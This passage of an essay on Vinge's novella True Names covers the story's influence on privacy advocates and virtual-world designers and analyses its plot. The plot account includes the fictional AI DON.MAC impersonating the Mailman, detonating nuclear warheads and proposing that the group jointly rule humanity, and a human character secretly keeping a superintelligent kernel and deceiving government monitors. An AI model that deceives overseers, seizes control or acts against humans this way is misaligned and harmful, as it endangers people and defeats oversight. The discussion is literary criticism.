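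The Mailman is a more serious problem for reading the story as a defence of privacy. The Coven accepts him for a couple of years without knowing who he is, because its members also hide their identities from one another. He uses that time to hunt for their True Names. Secrecy in the story therefore best protects whoever has the most computing power, and in this case that is not the individual.

The Coven's secrecy also restrains its members, because it can be broken. Erythrina says that only fear of exposure keeps some warlocks from trying to take over, and the government counts on the same fear. Exposure frightens people because they have homes and bodies that an enemy can reach. The Mailman has no True Name in this sense, so nobody can threaten to expose him. A defender of secret identities can answer that abolishing them wouldn't have exposed the Mailman either, since there was no legal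 person to register, and would only have revealed his opponents to him sooner.

The novella also says little about companies collecting personal data. Today, as Abbate notes, many users worry about identity theft and what businesses do with their records. She compares a Social Security number to a True Name, because a thief who has it can ruin its owner's credit. Vinge anticipated this connection by including an identification number when he gives Pollack's True Name in full.

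### Influence and later praise

May used the novella's vocabulary in 1988 and repeatedly explained where he had found it. The designers of Habitat are just as explicit about their debt to it. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990) describes Habitat as one of the first attempts at a very large commercial world for many users, running on an ordinary online service. It could hold thousands of people, and Morningstar and Farmer say they went on adventures, fell in love, married and divorced. They concluded that such a world depends more on how people interact than on the technology, much as Vinge's fictional network relied on a low-bandwidth connection and the user's imagination.

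Mark Pesce, who helped create VRML, an early format for three-dimensional graphics on the web, wrote in 1999 that he was one of the people who had "dedicated their professional careers" to realizing Vinge's vision. This is strong testimony, though it comes from an essay written for a book in the novella's honour. There is much less evidence that the novella influenced Danny Hillis, who invented the Connection Machine, a supercomputer with a very large number of processors, in 1983. In a note in a 1992 article, he recommended *True Names* to readers who wanted ideas about virtual worlds, which shows that he admired the story but not that it influenced his machine.

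Pesce and the Habitat designers mainly took from Vinge the idea of a shared imaginary world, and they said less about hiding from the state. The reading of *True Names* as a story about privacy had its main practical effect through May and the cypherpunks, and through Foner, who built privacy protections into his research on online communities.

Other tributes, such as Richard Stallman's, praise the novella without claiming any influence. Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999) says the novella had come to read more like reportage than speculation, and compares its heroes' precautions to those of the cryptographers of the day. In the article, Vinge recalls a friend who found *True Names* "too far out" when it appeared. She reread it four years later and told him it was "really too conventional".

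### What Vinge said about it

Vinge knew that his story had helped motivate the early cypherpunks. In *Vinge's True Email name ?*, May (1995) recalls talking to him at a party and reports that he was "generally pleased" by the story's influence, though this doesn't show that he agreed with them.

Vinge's own public remarks are more guarded. Kelly introduced their 1995 interview by asking whether privacy is possible online and whether society should tolerate anonymity, but he didn't put these questions to Vinge. Asked how the story had held up, Vinge said that some participants in online games were already robots, and that "you never quite know who you're dealing with". He was thinking of the uncertainty that anonymity creates, and didn't say whether anonymity was worth having. Later he said that technology was nearly out of control and that people had less and less power to restrain it. May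 also thought the technology was unstoppable, but he was confident that it would weaken governments, and Vinge made no such prediction.

In his introduction to the 2001 edition, Vinge named a different idea as one of the story's central features, that a worldwide network would be "a kind of place for its users".

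## A story of people who gain godlike power

Mr. Slippery and Erythrina set out to find the Mailman before he kills them, not to rule anything. They keep taking more computing power because they never have quite enough. In what seems to be well under an hour, they go from holding a limited federal permit to controlling nearly every computer on Earth and in orbit.

### The ascent

In Vinge's novella, the government authorises only the first step. Virginia's superiors let the two warlocks into the federal system at a single point, the Laurel, Maryland, end of the old ARPA network, where officials choose the passwords and watch what they do. Within fifteen seconds, the warlocks know more about the inner workings of the Justice and Welfare departments than the Coven had learned in fifteen months. They have reason to hurry, because a Japanese launch laser has just struck the communications satellite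 where they met, and Mr. Slippery is sure that the Mailman aimed it.

Searching the space-probe records for aliens should take several hours, but Mr. Slippery notices that his federal powers also let him use other people's processors. He checks that he won't disturb air traffic control or hospital life support, then takes computing power from several hundred strangers, whose data sets automatically switch to other resources. Erythrina does much the same on the other coast. They act without permission, but they do little harm and finish the search in minutes.

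When they find no aliens, Erythrina complains that they have done little more than federal staff could have done in a couple of months. Their reason for taking more power is weaker this time. Mr. Slippery feels like a small boy in a candy shop, and he admits to himself that the police may not have intended this. "Okay," he says, "let's pig it." They take spare capacity along all the main east–west networks and become the biggest users in North America.

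The new connections nearly destroy him. Ten million phone conversations and the whole continent's video pour into his mind at once, and he panics. Erythrina tells him to use everything he controls, "not just the inputs". A brain processes most of what the eyes and ears send it before any of it reaches consciousness, and the continent's computers can do the same for him. He spreads his thinking across them to survive, and this changes him more than anything else in the story. He can now make sense of the data and follow more than three hundred million lives through their payments, calls and flights.

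The two then find the Mailman's traces all over the civilian networks, but they can't find him. They conclude that he must be abroad, inside the military, or both. Mr. Slippery objects that if they seize military systems, the government will think the threat has tripled. Erythrina answers that the Mailman is watching them too and will kill them if they fail. Mr. Slippery thinks this is easy for her to say, since none of her enemies knows her True Name. But he agrees, and they take over computers in Europe and Asia and break into the American command system.

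By now the officials in their bunker fear the warlocks more than they feared the Mailman, and they try to kill Pollack at home. He tries to take control of an orbiting laser aiming at his house, but DON.MAC already controls it. Erythrina destroys the laser with another one, and the fight that follows draws in nearly all the connected processing power in the world. When DON.MAC is gone, Pollack and Erythrina hold all of it.

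Anyone who believes the Mailman is about to win can defend each of these decisions, but together they amount to a coup, and no official agreed to any step after the first.

### What the battle costs

Vinge gives no death toll. DON.MAC says few people have died so far, because hospitals and aircraft have some computing of their own. But Mr. Slippery sees thousands of planes circling over airports from London to Christchurch, and he knows local computers can't land them all before some run out of fuel. After the battle, the narrator mentions aircraft "now making for safe landing" but doesn't say whether any crashed.

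Phones and video stop working, and nearly a billion people stare at blank screens. DON.MAC sets off three warheads in their Utah silos to show what he can do. As he loses, he detonates missiles across the middle of the United States, but Erythrina and Mr. Slippery keep dismantling him. Continuing may well be the quickest way to save everyone else, but the narrator mentions only that the risk to the two of them is small.

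The lost data and working time cause the depression that follows. The government keeps the battle secret and publicly blames programming errors and vandals. Pollack doubts that the American bureaucracies could have survived without the repairs he and Erythrina have made since, but he can't decide whether the two of them saved the country or betrayed it.

### DON.MAC's offer

During a pause in the fighting, DON.MAC proposes an alliance with Mr. Slippery and Erythrina. He argues well, though Erythrina will soon identify him as a program by his lack of imagination. He says the three of them have more in common with one another than with the government. They could exterminate the human race, so they can certainly rule it, provided they don't fight among themselves. He also tells Mr. Slippery that even if he destroys DON.MAC and comes home obediently, officials will kill him because they consider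 him too dangerous to live.

Mr. Slippery finds that last point chillingly sensible. As they talk, soldiers are looking for his house. Their superiors have realised that he can forge any order, so they have told the men to ignore all messages until Roger Pollack is dead. For now he can only keep them lost by tampering with the directories and street maps they use.

Erythrina never answers DON.MAC's argument about what the government will do. She works out that nobody is behind his face, so his offer of a partnership is false. He had let them think he was the Mailman, but later, when he is losing, he tells them the Mailman will still forgive them. This discredits him as a partner, but his argument could still be right.

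### Why they refuse

Once the Mailman is gone, Erythrina herself suggests in a hushed voice that she and Mr. Slippery could rule, though protecting their bodies might be tricky at first. He replies that a lot of people would have to die, because enough independent military forces remain that they would need nuclear blackmail. She has already simulated it and found that they would have to destroy four major cities, perhaps six, and more if any command centres are hidden from them. They would also need a human secret police to deal with people who began to operate outside the network. She concludes that they would be worse than the government they replaced.

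The losses are heavy because their power ends where the network does. They can alter almost anything that passes through a computer, but they have much less control over a soldier who has stopped listening to his radio.

Their stated objection is to the casualties. Neither of them says that two people have no right to govern five billion, and Erythrina took the idea seriously enough to simulate a takeover. It is unclear what they would have done if the simulation had shown no bloodshed. She also says, "You can't do it and neither can I", which sounds more like a judgment of their characters than a calculation, but it is a weak reason to trust anyone with that much power a second time.

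They then give up their power in stages. Mr. Slippery lays false trails that should delay the soldiers for several hours, and negotiates safe passage with the federal programs before he speaks to a human. As he shuts down one ability after another, he feels like a lobotomy patient who only vaguely knows what he has lost. Then he notices that Erythrina is descending more slowly than he is, and it occurs to him that one person could rule as easily as two. He tries to go back, but he is already weaker than the government. For those moments, only Erythrina's own restraint protects anyone from her, but she gives up her power too.

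DON.MAC's prediction proves wrong, at least for the ten weeks the story covers afterwards. Pollack explains why when he refuses to give Virginia his friends' names. He says her superiors fear an unknown person with the same power even more than they fear him and Erythrina, and a paranoid organisation won't train its own people to guard against such a person. Her superiors already know him and Erythrina, and know that they "turned back from the brink".

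Virginia is impressed, since she has always believed that power corrupts. But she also says the government could hardly tolerate either of them if there weren't two. It lets only one onto the Other Plane at a time, so that it always has the other in reserve as a weapon. This safeguard depends on rivalry more than trust, and it assumes that Erythrina leaves the network when she disconnects.

### What Erythrina kept

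She doesn't leave it. During her slow descent she studied the Mailman's remains and worked out how to adapt his kernel to take in any personality. Each time she goes onto the Other Plane, she moves a little more of herself into the kernel. She compares herself to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who hoped in old age to spread his interests so widely that he would scarcely notice his own death.

Part of her mind already depends on a machine. Her attention has wandered since her stroke, so she has written a program that keeps a thirty-second backup of her short-term memory. When it detects a lapse on the Other Plane, it forces her attention back and reloads the memory. In a serious lapse, it can fill in for her for several seconds. Mr. Slippery once saw her freeze mid-conversation and assumed her connection was passing from one satellite to another.

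Erythrina gives up only part of her power. She lets go of the world's computers when she could have kept control of them, and she helps to restore them. But she keeps the knowledge of how to build something like the Mailman, and she hides it from the government and from Pollack, her partner. She also remains powerful enough to fool the state. When she tells Pollack all this, the agents listening in hear only tearful small talk that she has invented.

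For now her new self would be as slow as the Mailman, but she means to design faster processors.

Vinge gives good evidence of Erythrina's character. She came back when she could have ruled alone, and she tells Pollack the truth, including that he could probably still stop her. But when Wiley J. Bastard, a warlock she controls, started to defy her, she wished she had put more pressure on him.

Pollack's way of judging Erythrina is also weak. He had meant to shoot her if she turned out to be a new Mailman. After the building guards take his pistol, he decides with some relief that he doesn't need a complicated test, because he will survive if she is innocent. But his survival shows only that she doesn't want to kill him. By the time she asks for his verdict, he is moved by her frailty and very fond of her. He could still warn Virginia, but he expects that the government would then kill Erythrina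 at once, without a trial. He must either trust her completely or have her killed, and he has nobody to consult.

Pollack's reflection on this is unsettling. He thinks every race must pass through a few years or decades when its "future slavery or greatness rests on the goodwill of one or two persons", and he thanks God that it was Ery and not the Mailman. If he is right, humanity's future depends far more on who happens to gain this power first than on laws or elections. The two warlocks gained it by accident, and one of them kept a way to regain it.

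Pollack consoles himself that the danger will pass. Processors keep getting faster, so everyone, including him, will one day have the computing power that now takes a planet's resources. For each of five billion people to have that much, the total would have to double about 32 times, which would take about 64 years at one doubling every two years. Pollack, who remembers the 1990s from childhood, would be very old. Until then, everyone else would depend on Erythrina's goodwill, including her willingness to let them catch up.

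### The case for amplified people

Abbate notes that Vinge had been interested in using computers to raise human intelligence since at least a story he published in 1966. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a version of his essay on the singularity, he argues for this approach openly, calling it intelligence amplification and contrasting it with building a separate artificial mind. He counts ordinary tools as early examples. A person with a doctorate and a good workstation, he writes, could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He thinks amplification is a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind, and extending that mind is easier than fully understanding it and then building another.

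Amplification would also let people take part in what came next. In the best future Vinge can imagine, humans become their own successors, and their knowledge of their roots tempers any injustice. He proposes practical steps such as chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and direct links to the brain. He says even a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help people who have had strokes. Erythrina is a stroke patient, though her Portal is far faster than that.

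The battle fits this argument. DON.MAC has more processing power than either warlock, but he lacks originality because he is a program without a person. The two human minds, each enlarged by the same kind of machinery, beat him together.

Abbate quotes Mark Pesce, a virtual reality designer who took the novella as a guide for his career, as saying its core theme is that mastering reality "by magical technique opens hidden possibilities of human being". He calls the warlocks "decidedly post-human" because their spells act on the real world. His interest in magic went beyond metaphor, and Wired's *TechnoPagans* (1995) opens with a portrait of him. However, that article traces his work on virtual reality to Gibson's *Neuromancer*, which suggests that his later tribute to Vinge somewhat overstates the novella's influence on him.

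"Post-human" fairly describes the warlocks at the height of the battle, but it fits Pollack less well afterwards. At home he feels like a husk of what he was, and remembers even his more limited work on the Other Plane as a fish might imagine flying in an aeroplane. "Magical technique" leaves out how the warlocks got their powers. They had been skilled for years, but gained godlike power only after taking over other people's computers.

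Vinge himself makes the best criticism of the idea that enhanced people would be safer than machines. He says he had hoped to find that amplifying people was clearly safer, but couldn't. He thought amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, while a mind built from scratch might be much kinder. This criticism fits the Coven, whose members had been trying to enslave one another long before the Mailman arrived. It fits the ending less well, since the old woman spared the cities and the mind built from scratch was killing people.

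Good character might not last, either. Vinge argues that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would start to resemble "a repeating tape loop". But he asks what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have with the person it used to be. Pollack imagines Erythrina as a guardian angel for thousands of years, but he is judging her as she is now and can't know what she will become.

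### Would the copy be Erythrina?

In his afterword, Minsky asks whether the computer people at the end of the story would be genuine extensions of the originals or new "person-things" that merely resemble them. He imagines Erythrina's enlarged copy living on, sharing its new home with an enlarged copy of Roger, and the two falling in love. He then asks what they would have in common with the people they came from.

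Minsky says we have to know what a self is before we can answer. For him it is the small conscious part of the mind, which steers the rest with simple symbols. His example is turning a corner on foot. A walker tips toward the inside of the turn, begins to fall, and catches himself on the next step, which leaves him facing a new way. Hundreds of muscles, bones and joints take part, but all he consciously thinks is something like "go that way".

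Minsky suspects that the brain contains perhaps a hundred kinds of computer, which evolved over some four hundred million years and share no language. People can't consciously translate what these computers do, because the computers' languages are too small and specialised for their terms to match those of conscious thought. People can only invoke them through symbols, much as a warlock casts a spell without following every signal in the network.

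He concludes from this that life inside a machine could be very much like ordinary life, since people are already processes running in machinery they can't see. This answers whether a copy could have a life like ours, but not whether Erythrina's copy would be Erythrina. According to Abbate, his argument implies that there is no real difference between an ordinary mind, a human joined to computers, and an intelligent program. But two minds of the same kind can still be different people, as identical twins are.

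If Minsky is right about the self, Erythrina knows her own mind only through its symbols, so she can't be sure that the growing kernel "is also truly me", as she believes. She could copy her memories, opinions and sense of humour, miss something underneath, and never notice. Her friends might not notice either, since DON.MAC's simulator fooled the other warlocks. Unlike the simulator, Erythrina's kernel should produce a mind that is really aware, but awareness alone wouldn't make it her.

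Erythrina is moving into the kernel gradually, which makes it more plausible that she will still be herself than if she were copied after death. She will have lived partly in the kernel for some time before her body dies, so there need be no single moment when one person stops and another starts. But software can run in several places at once, and DON.MAC had planted spare copies of himself that woke whenever the warlocks erased the one running. If somebody started two copies of the finished Erythrina, both would remember the flat in Providence, and the gradual transfer wouldn't show which of them was her.

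Whether Erythrina's transfer succeeds also affects how far the ending supports using computers to amplify human minds. *Vico's Singularity*, an essay written soon after Vinge's death, traces two opposed beliefs about AI to his 1993 argument. Some people fear that uncontrollable machines will crush civilisation, and others hope that humans enhanced by AI will flourish. Erythrina hopes to be one of those enhanced humans, but she is using the kernel of an uncontrollable machine to do it. Once her body dies, the computers will have no living brain to amplify. If the transfer has failed, the power that Pollack entrusted to a friend will belong to a new artificial mind with her memories.
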